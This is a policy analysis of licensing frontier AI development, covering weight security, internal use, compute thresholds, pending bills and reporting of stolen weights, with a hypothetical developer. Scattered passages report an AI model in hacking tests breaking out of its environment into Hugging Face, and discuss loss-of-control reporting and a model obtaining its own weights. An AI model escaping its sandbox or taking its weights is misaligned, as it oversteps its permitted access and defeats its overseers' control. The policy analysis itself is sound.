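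A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite problem, because more developers can afford to exceed it each year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would raise the threshold over time so that it affected only a few frontier systems. That keeps the workload manageable, but training methods also improve. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with only 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. A rising threshold could therefore exempt a new model as capable as an older one that had needed a license. This makes sense if the license is meant for whichever models are most advanced, but much less if it is meant to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of the wrong hands.

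*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that compute thresholds become less effective as developers depend less on pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Certified Safe* would give officials some discretion to review models that are slightly below the threshold or have an unusual design. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow more discretion. Under its "rolling threshold", the head of the new department alone would decide what counts as advanced AI, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Developers would find it harder to plan, because the threshold could change after they ordered chips but before they started training.

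The applicant is whoever plans the run, whether it owns the computers or rents them. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, so that a developer could not avoid the threshold by ordering half of a run from each of two providers. A large run is also hard to hide. Alder's would need

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (120 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

or about 29,000 chips if each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

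*Certified Safe* rates secret training as one of the easier violations to detect, partly because a 2023 executive order required owners of the largest computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a licensing law would have to restore the requirement. The 2025 proposal for a rising threshold would also allow only developers that follow the rules to accumulate that much computing power.

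### What the developer shows before training

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development license require the developer to have adequate security against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

Security has to be in place from the first day of training, because every snapshot of the model is worth protecting. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator rate data centers by the attackers they can resist, much as RAND does, and require a higher rating for a more capable model. The requirement would also cover any other place the developer kept the weights, and the code and login details that give employees access to them. An inspector could check most of this before training began. Anthropic set itself a similar condition when it postponed its next main training run, but under a license, an official would decide when the security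 was good enough.

The risk assessment is harder, because the model does not exist yet. *Certified Safe* would have the developer describe the model's design and training data, state how much computing each stage will use, and predict the model's test scores at set points during training, each with a margin of error. Developers can base these predictions on scaling laws, which relate the computing and data that go into a model to how well it predicts text. They have a reason to be accurate, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security and underestimating them risks a forced pause. But scaling laws predict general performance better than particular skills, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the method may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

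*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favors requiring developers to make a safety case for releasing a model before they begin to develop it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Most of that evidence comes from testing the finished model, so requiring it before development seems too demanding. But a developer can reasonably show before training that it will be able to guard the model, test it, and stop the run if something goes wrong.

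An incident register is a running record of accidents and near misses. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a team at OpenAI saw early signs of trouble. If the team had entered them in a register that inspectors read, someone outside the company might have asked about them. However, a register can only include problems that someone notices.

### Checks during training

Suppose Alder predicts that its model will solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks by day 60, and it solves 55 percent. *Certified Safe* would have Alder revise its later predictions. If the new ones were much higher, Alder would have to strengthen its security to match. In an extreme case, such as a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator's board of independent experts and officials could stop the run. Alder could later resume from its last snapshot, so a pause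 would delay training and leave machines idle, but Alder would keep the work already done. It would still have to guard the snapshot during the pause.

Inspectors would also visit during the training run to check that the security measures were in use and that the data and amount of computing matched those in the application.

Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer would draw up the requirements for deployment, so that they don't start from nothing when training ends. The FAA's requirements for airplanes are exact. For example, emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger airplane. *Certified Safe* describes writing a similar list for AI as one of the hardest problems for its scheme, because nobody can be sure they have thought of every danger.

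A license to train a model is easier to administer than a license to release one in one respect, which is that an inspector can check security measures such as a rule that two people must approve each access to the weights. Permission to release a model depends much more on how people might use it, and no test can prove that it will never help anyone build a weapon.

### Storage, internal use and release

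When training ends, the developer has a file of model weights that it can store, use or give to others. Even if the developer never uses the model, the security conditions should last until it deletes the weights or lawfully publishes them. The conditions should also bind anyone else who holds a copy, such as a cloud company or an outside tester.

*Certified Safe* treats internal use as a form of deployment. Once a model passes its tests, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that lists what the developer may do with the model, and anything else is illegal. The proposal suggests that a model for trusted employees might, for example, face fewer requirements about bias than one for the public. But some requirements should be stricter for internal use, because employees may run a model with fewer safeguards and let it change the company's code.

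Read strictly, this scheme would keep staff from using a model until it had passed every test, which could leave serious faults undiscovered. OpenAI found such faults in its long-running model only because staff had started to use it. A better rule would allow internal use in two steps. Alder could first let fifty researchers try the model for a month on isolated machines, but would need further permission before using it to write code for its products or help train a successor.

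Release also needs more than one kind of permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats API access and the release of weights as requiring separate approvals, which makes sense because the government can reverse its decision only on API access.

The license would be easiest to break through internal use. Alder needs 29,000 chips to train its model, but a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on half a dozen newer chips. After a fully supervised training run, the company could secretly copy the weights and let its engineers use them immediately. It could also show officials one model and run another. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized deployment among the deepest problems for its scheme and recommends protecting employees who report it. It cites Volkswagen, which installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned this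 in 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them.

Officials could also monitor the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a stricter plan, in which governments ban training above a threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. If dangerous models existed anyway, inspectors would either look for forbidden work, including AI research, or verify that the chips were running only approved models. This would probably catch Alder if it used an unapproved model in a monitored data center, but the plan would not cover a group as small as half a dozen chips in an office.

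### Licensing the company or the model

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government can license either an activity or the organization that carries it out. A company license would depend on whether a developer is fit to hold dangerous models, so officials would examine its security, its checks on staff and its incident register. The license could last for years and cover every experiment the company runs. Developers make many trial runs before the final one, and if each needed its own permission, officials would have little time for other work.

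A company license is not enough on its own, because a well-run company can still train a model that is too dangerous for its level of security. Alder's data center might be secure enough for this year's model but not for next year's. The government would therefore also need to approve individual models, at least those above the threshold.

The FAA approves factories separately from the designs of the airplanes they build, and *Certified Safe* proposes to do the same with data centers and models. The Sanders–Casar bill also appears to include both kinds of approval, since The News International reports that the department would license laboratories and authorize advanced development.

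Whether the government licenses individual models or whole companies affects what it can threaten. Withdrawing permission for one model lets the rest of the company keep operating, but withdrawing a company's license may also shut down products that hospitals and banks depend on, so officials will hesitate to do it. The Sanders–Casar bill relies heavily on severe penalties, including what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. An agency would also need smaller penalties that it could use often, such as pausing a training run or restricting who may use a model.

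The FRONTIER Act would license the independent organizations that assess AI developers, not the developers or their models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company would not need permission to begin development, but the commerce secretary could suspend it if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Pathogens, test flights and nuclear material

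Supporters of a development license point out that governments already control some dangerous things before anyone sells them. Anderljung and colleagues cite dangerous pathogens and experimental aircraft, and nuclear material is another example. Each set of rules controls something different, and none was written to control a digital file such as a model's weights.

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Laboratories that hold these agents, even if only in storage, must register, follow handling rules, let the government vet the people who will have access, and accept inspections. Although the process is called registration, it works as a license because a laboratory needs government approval before it can hold the agents.

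This is the closest of the three comparisons, because a thief can grow a stolen sample into a larger supply, just as they could copy stolen weights. A similar rule for weights would apply to everyone who held a copy. In 2023 Meta decided for itself which researchers could have LLaMA. Under such a rule, each university would have needed approved storage before it received the file, and each researcher would have needed clearance. That would probably have made the leak less likely, though approved holders also make mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for years, believing it was dead.

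The comparison fails in two ways. The government can list the dangerous pathogens, but a new model's abilities are partly unknown. The program also controls the organisms but not information about them. A laboratory needs approval to hold the 1918 influenza virus, but anyone can download its complete genetic sequence, which researchers published in 2005. Weights are more like the sequence than the virus, although making the virus from its sequence takes a laboratory and considerable skill, while running a model takes only computers.

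A company can build an experimental airplane without the FAA's permission, but it needs a special certificate to fly it. Until tests show that the airplane is controllable, it has to stay in an assigned area. It generally may not fly over crowded places or carry passengers for pay. Similar limits would suit the first weeks of a model's internal use. Alder could test its model in isolation but not yet use it for commercial work.

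However, air traffic controllers can see when an airplane leaves its area, whereas OpenAI's security staff did not notice for days that the company's models had left theirs. An airplane in a hangar is also fairly harmless, but stored weights can be stolen, and a rule that applied only from the first flight would do nothing to prevent that.

Companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold plutonium or enriched uranium, but two of the safeguards it requires would not work for model weights. The first is that security rules get stricter as the quantity increases, with the strictest applying from about five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. This would not suit weights because one copy of a model is as useful to a thief as a thousand. The second is that license holders regularly measure their stock and compare it with their records, because a shortage may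 mean that someone has stolen material. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer would have to look for signs of theft in its access logs and network traffic instead.

Nuclear rules are a better guide to controlling chips, which are physical, expensive and easy to count. *The Closing Window* applies this approach to AI chips. A bill in the British Parliament is broader, and would monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence, meaning any resources or inputs usable to develop it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced it in September. Controlling chips can stop a developer from training a model and can limit how widely a thief uses one, but it cannot prevent the model file from being stolen or leaked.

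### Alder's eight months

Suppose Alder starts training a model in month 0 and finishes in month 4, when its staff begin to use it. Alder plans to release the model in month 8, but someone steals the weights in month 5. The table compares a license for release alone with one that covers training, storage, internal use and release. It leaves out duties under other laws, such as the state laws on reporting incidents.

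| Date | Deployment license | Development license |
|---|---|---|
| Before month 0 | No duties. | Alder needs a company license and permission for this run. It must show its security, its incident register and its predictions of what the model will be able to do. |
| Month 0: training starts | No duties. | Alder may train only at the approved site. It must test snapshots, report surprises and admit inspectors. |
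| Month 4: staff use begins | No duties, because staff are not outsiders. | Alder needs permission for internal use, with limits on who may use the model and for what. |
| Month 5: theft | No duty to have prevented the theft or to report it. | Alder must already have the required security in place. It must report the theft, and the regulator can pause its work. |
| Month 8: planned release | Alder must pass the tests for release. | Alder must pass the same tests, and the regulator takes the theft into account. |

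A deployment license could have some effect before month 8. If the regulator required proof that Alder had guarded the weights since training began, Alder would have a reason to protect them from the start. But nobody would inspect its security until three months after the theft.

Whether the development license would have prevented the theft depends on the thief. If the regulator had required security at RAND's level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders, Alder would have had to limit who could reach the weights and watch how they used that access. A gang that got in through a contractor's old password would then probably have failed. A dishonest employee would have found the theft harder, but one who needed to handle the weights for work might still have found a way. A determined foreign intelligence service would probably have succeeded. The regulator could have demanded level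 5, but parts of that do not exist yet, so in practice it would have been refusing permission to train, which is the only certain way to prevent the theft of a model.

The development license would also have governed what the staff did with the model from month 4. It could have required Alder to isolate its hacking tests from the internet and monitor them, which might have prevented a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would not have stopped engineers from secretly using an extra copy, unless a colleague reported them or the regulator was monitoring the chips.

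Once the weights were stolen, the regulator could not get them back under either license. But if Alder reported the theft in month 5, the regulator could warn likely victims, make other developers close the same security gap, and reconsider what delaying the release would achieve. Alder might be reluctant to report the theft if it expected to lose its license. The law should therefore punish a company more heavily for poor security and concealment than for the theft itself, so that a company that had followed the rules could safely report a loss.

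All of this assumes that Alder notices. If it doesn't, it will apply for release in month 8 as planned, and under either license the regulator will assess the model in the belief that Alder has the only copy.

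## Objections to licensing development, and replies

A company such as Alder could meet every condition of a development license and still have its weights stolen or leaked. Critics argue that such a license would cost a great deal and leave the main dangers in place. Better drafting would answer some of their objections, but others apply to any version of the license.

### Thieves and foreign developers

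Thieves will not apply for a license, and neither will developers in countries that don't require one. Meanwhile, law-abiding companies have to wait for approval, which gives foreign rivals time to catch up. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin's warning that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". She was objecting to fifty different state laws, but a slow federal license would raise the same worry.

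Supporters reply that the license regulates the company that holds the weights. Bank robbers ignore banking rules too, but a rule requiring banks to install good vaults still prevents robberies. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposes using licenses this way to secure the computing clusters where developers train frontier models.

This reply is convincing about criminals but less so about foreign intelligence services, which only the most expensive security might stop. It is least convincing about foreign developers, who can train their own models if they can get the chips. That weakness matters more if the regulator uses the license to refuse a developer permission to train than if it requires the developer to guard its weights. Refusal gives up some of the developer's lead and delays a dangerous ability only until a foreign developer reaches it, whereas guarding the weights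 helps to protect that lead.

### Large companies and open research

In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licenses would concentrate AI in a few companies. If thousands of products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. A month later Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, answered *Frontier AI Regulation* with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that people who have a full model are far more powerful than people who can only use products built on it, so restricting who may hold models would concentrate power.

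All three have since made similar arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to stop models from spreading and prefer making society more resilient to misuse. In 2024 Howard urged lawmakers to regulate the deployment of AI systems but not the release of models. Some supporters of licensing share part of the concern. Smith, for example, warns that overbroad rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

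A high compute threshold protects most researchers who train their own models. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, the figure used for Alder, a university with 500 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ ÷ (500 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than six years. But many researchers depend on weights that somebody else has published, and a license that required developers to guard their weights would reduce the supply. This part of the objection survives. Supporters can argue that the loss is worth accepting for the most dangerous models, but they cannot say that open research would lose nothing.

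The cost of security would also burden small companies more than large ones. If adequate security cost $50 million, it would add 10 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run and 50 percent to the cost of a $100 million run. Exempting small companies is a poor solution, because a company with little revenue can still have a model worth stealing. A congressional draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers whose corporate group had revenue above $50 million, which would have left out a well-funded newcomer with nothing to sell yet. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, covers any developer that trains a model past 10²⁶ operations.

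Separate licenses for data centers, which Smith and *Certified Safe* both suggest, would help more. A small developer could rent space in an approved center and share the cost of guarding it with the other tenants.

### Judging a model before it exists

Smith accepts that the science of testing AI is at an early stage. If experts cannot fully assess a finished model, officials are unlikely to be able to assess one that is only planned. They might approve every application, or refuse some based on guesswork.

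However, most of the conditions that apply before training concern the developer's security and conduct, which officials can check before the model exists. They can judge the model itself later. Nuclear regulation already separates such decisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that an American company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it.

It is still hard to decide how much security to require, because that depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If the forecast is too low, the weights may sit behind weak defenses for weeks before a test reveals the mistake. The regulator could avoid this by requiring enough security for the top of the forecast range.

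The objection is much stronger when an agency refuses permission to train. American courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes decisions that run counter to the evidence. Before training, an agency would seldom have much evidence that a particular model would be dangerous. It could more easily defend a refusal based on the applicant's poor security.

### Cheaper and more dispersed training

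A compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

in 2030, which is below even the European Union's threshold. Developers might also divide a run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet, where inspectors of large data centers would not see it.

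The threshold could be updated regularly. The Great American AI Act draft would have had an official recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model every year, though Congress would still have had to adopt them. A more serious problem is that lowering the threshold as an ability comes to require less computation would bring in many more people. The university with 500 chips could reach 6 × 10²⁴ operations in less than five months. A license meant for a handful of companies would then cover academic departments, and the objection about open research would fully apply again.

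The hardest objection to answer is that training may keep getting cheaper, in which case a license for the largest runs can delay the spread of a new ability by a few years but cannot contain it permanently. The delay is still valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new diseases, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. A license does not replace that work.

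### A second copy in the government's hands

Under S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill that would make developers join a federal testing program, the Energy Department could request detailed information about a model's training and design, and even its weights. Every extra copy gives a thief another chance. If the weights had a 5 percent chance of being stolen from the developer each year, and independently the same chance at the department, the chance of at least one theft would be

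1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent.

The actual risks of theft are unknown, but a department that held several companies' models would attract more attackers than any one company. Governments have lost control of hacking tools before. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world, used one that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

Smith considers placing a licensing body in the Energy Department, partly because the department already handles nuclear secrets. It might well guard weights better than companies whose security is reportedly at or below RAND's level 3. But it has little need to copy them, because officials can test a model on the developer's machines. They can also compute the file's hash there and take away only that short number, which they could later use to check whether the developer had substituted another file.

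The Great American AI Act draft took a similar approach to private auditors. It would have required developers to give auditors access to records, staff and systems, but let developers impose reasonable security rules. Auditors would have had to report any important limit on their access. This objection is therefore a reason to amend S. 2938 rather than to reject licensing. A regulator would still need strong security of its own, because it would hold descriptions of every developer's defenses, which would be useful to a thief.

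### Free speech

A developer could challenge a license as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher, who consider licensing sound policy, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a federal appeals court sided in 1999 with a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program. The decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. An opponent could also argue that a language model's function is to produce text, so nobody can separate the machine from the expression.

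Losing that argument would not end a licensing system, because courts can accept a requirement to get permission before speaking if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has the burden of justifying a refusal. The Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic in June 2026 would have been hard to defend under these rules, since it did not explain how the company could regain permission.

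Courts are stricter when a rule depends on what the speech is about. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on the content of the model's output, so the government might have to prove that the test was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could prove this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

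A license to develop a model may be easier to defend on free speech grounds than a license to release one, because rules about locked servers and isolated tests apply regardless of what the model writes. The development license would be harder to defend if it also stopped researchers from publishing their methods. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such a ban only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

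### Agency power and the need for a clear statute

A president probably could not create a development license by executive order. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a safe basis for licensing. The Biden administration used this law on military supplies to require reports from AI developers, but the law helps the government secure scarce goods, while a license would restrict access to them.

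Congress can remove this objection by passing a statute, but a statute meant to cover training, storage and internal use should name all three. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress let an agency license "deployment" and used California's definition, the agency could not simply decide later that the word included training or internal use.

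Speed is a separate problem. Before an agency can adopt a major rule, the White House may take 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review may take another 90. With 60 days for comments, that makes

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

without counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Only about four months passed between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Fable 5.

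Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, shorten the comment period or allow emergency rules. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. But small companies and researchers also rely on public comments to find out about bad rules and object to them, so a faster procedure would worsen the earlier worry about large companies. Emergency rules that expired unless the agency completed the full process would be a reasonable compromise.

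Developers may also be entitled to a fair hearing. Mark and Scher consider this a minor risk, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This would be especially important if an agency could suspend a license halfway through an expensive training run.

### Free development and regulated use

Many American politicians prefer a simpler approach, which leaves companies free to build models and regulates what people do with them. The argument is that the same model can write a poem or a computer virus, and the harm comes from how it is used. AI Central's *Free to Build* finds this approach in a White House order, a new Colorado law and the draft Great American AI Act, all from the spring and summer of 2026.

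The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This would have made a state license to train models illegal. States could still have regulated deployment and what followed it, and their general laws would still have applied. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists a California law on summaries of training data among those the draft would have overridden.

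Internal use makes this division hard to apply. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, but it defined "deploy" twice. For the developer's federal duties, it meant making a model available to a third party. In the section on state laws, it meant making a model "available for use", without mentioning a third party. If giving a model to staff counted as deployment under the state section, states could have regulated Anthropic's Model 2 as soon as employees began to use it. If not, months of internal use would have been "development", which states could not have regulated.

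Another weakness is that, under the section on state laws, a state could not have passed an AI law requiring a developer to guard an unreleased model's weights against theft. If a thief posted the model online, that would arguably have counted as deployment, because the section did not say that only a developer could deploy a model. The state could then have regulated what people did with the copies, but it would have been too late to prevent the theft. The state might have required protection for a model already on sale, but not for a stronger, unreleased one on the same servers.

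The draft would still have regulated development at the federal level. It would have required large developers to publish plans for securing unreleased weights and managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report stolen weights within 15 days of discovering the theft. These rules undermine the theory that only use needs regulating. The timing was also awkward, because the ban on state laws would have begun immediately, while developers would have had up to a year to publish their plans.

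The best argument for the ban is that companies need one set of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers had predicted in a June letter that the industry would use the ban to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The draft gave "deploy" two meanings, which would have left both sides with much to dispute.

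The sponsors have since moved away from the division. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would stop states only from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand even in those areas. A state that required permission to train a model might therefore be able to keep its security conditions. The bill would also give the federal government emergency power to suspend development and internal use, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

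## Rules that reach development without a license

The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt training or internal use, but developers would not need anyone's approval to begin either. Other laws and bills take a similar approach, requiring large developers to plan for danger, report thefts and accidents, and admit outside auditors, or letting officials stop work that has become dangerous. These rules mostly do not depend on when a model counts as deployed, so they can apply while the weights are on the developer's own servers.

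### Two precursors

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to companies developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. This duty began before there was a model to steal, but it only required companies to report, so a company that truthfully described poor security had complied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how the new administration replaced many of Biden's AI policies with ones meant to speed up development.

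California's SB 1047 would have gone further by imposing duties before training began. A developer planning to train a model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million would first have had to protect it against unauthorized access, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown requirement covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not stolen ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. A later state law, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the duty to have protections ready before training.

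### Duties on the company

The laws of California, New York and Illinois place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company can count as a frontier developer once it has begun training, so these duties can apply well before a release.

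A framework is meant to work before a theft, but the state can also enforce it afterwards. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer whose weights were stolen in month 5, had promised in its framework that two people would approve every access to the weights. If one employee could copy them alone, the state could seek a penalty for the broken promise. The state would have a much weaker case if Alder had promised only "appropriate security".

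*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the main complaint about letting companies write their own frameworks. It argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

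The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, partly addresses this. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for the security of unpublished weights. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The effect on security would depend on the requirements. Requiring defenses against criminal gangs would help prevent thefts, but requiring only that frameworks include a chapter on cybersecurity would add little to the state laws.

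In September, Senate negotiators discussed a more general standard. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. A flexible standard can keep up with new kinds of attack, but a developer might learn only after a theft that its security had not met the standard.

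Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They proposed applying rules to a developer based on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. One reason is that compute thresholds become less reliable as developers depend less on pretraining. Another is that many of the dangers come from the company as a whole. For example, a careless security team endangers every model on the company's servers, including experimental models that don't have names yet.

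The argument fits theft well, since a thief chooses a target by how well the company guards its model, not by whether the model is on sale. Its weakness is that a company that spends little may still have a dangerous model, perhaps because it distilled the model or started from published weights. A rule that applies to a company also doesn't bind whoever steals its weights.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents. "Large" developers would also need a framework. To count as large, a developer must, over the past three years, have both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would therefore have to report a theft, but would not need a published plan for preventing one.

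Anthropic's proposed framework for federal law would cover such a laboratory. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework would apply to any developer of very large models that has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. It is sensible to let spending alone qualify a developer, because a model can be worth stealing before it earns anything.

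The FRONTIER Act also contains a registration rule that resembles a development license. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department, and would owe $10,000 for each day without one. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company pays a fee. The rule is not a license because the department could not refuse a complete statement. Officials could use the statement to find whom to call after a theft, but not to judge how likely a theft was.

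### Reports of stolen weights

A duty to report begins after something has gone wrong. The rules differ in how long developers have to report, and in whether they must report a theft if nobody has used the stolen model yet.

| Law or bill | Does a theft count if nobody has been hurt? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | No. The theft must lead to death or injury | 15 days |
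| FRONTIER Act | Yes. Unauthorized access to the weights is enough | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, unless the model itself gets hold of its weights | 15 days |

New York's law takes much of its text from California's but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury.

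California's law does not require a developer to report a model's theft as a critical safety incident until the theft has led to someone's death or injury, which is a serious flaw. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer might never learn that the theft had led to such harm. A report is most useful earlier, while other developers can still look for the same intruder.

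No deadline is short enough to contain the file. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds to send, so in 72 hours a thief could send

259,200 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 32

complete copies, one after another. In 15 days the number would be 162. The shorter deadline is still better, because it gives possible victims and other developers an earlier warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A company that never checked its logs could therefore go for months without breaking the rule.

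The FRONTIER Act would also require a report whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if the model did no damage. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could dispute that interpretation, but it would be hard to deny that the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss of control. The rule would have made little difference to OpenAI's announcement of its role in that case, which came two days after its security staff noticed suspicious activity.

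The required reports would contain little information. A developer would have to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and state whether it involved internal use, though officials could add questions by regulation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill does not give the department the power to demand documents or testimony, which the board that investigates airplane crashes has. It also objects that employees could report an incident but would not be protected from being fired for doing so. ARI also criticizes the lack of whistleblower provisions. These omissions matter a great deal for unreleased models because employees may be the only people who know that something happened.

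Large developers would also have to send the department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. California already requires similar summaries. Unlike incident reports, these can arrive before a theft, and officials could learn from them that a company is relying heavily on a model it has no plans to sell.

### Outside audits

Audits recur on a schedule, whatever stage a model has reached. The Illinois law will require large frontier developers to be audited every year, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require the same of large developers nationwide, starting a year after it became law.

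The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework. An auditor might discover in time to prevent a theft that former contractors still had working passwords. But if the framework didn't require the company to cancel old passwords, the auditor could still find that the company had complied. The audit could also come too late, since a developer could train a model, use it internally and lose it to a thief between audits.

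The bill adds a stricter review for the biggest companies. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a federally licensed verifier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that this would cover about five companies. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information undermined an earlier finding. The reviews would expressly include internal use.

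Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it relies on verifiers and doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. This is sensible because methods of stealing and guarding weights change faster than Congress can update a law. But the licensed verifier would have limited power. It could recommend repairs, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to make the repairs, although later regulations might. A company could therefore publish an unfavorable report and carry on, unless the danger was imminent.

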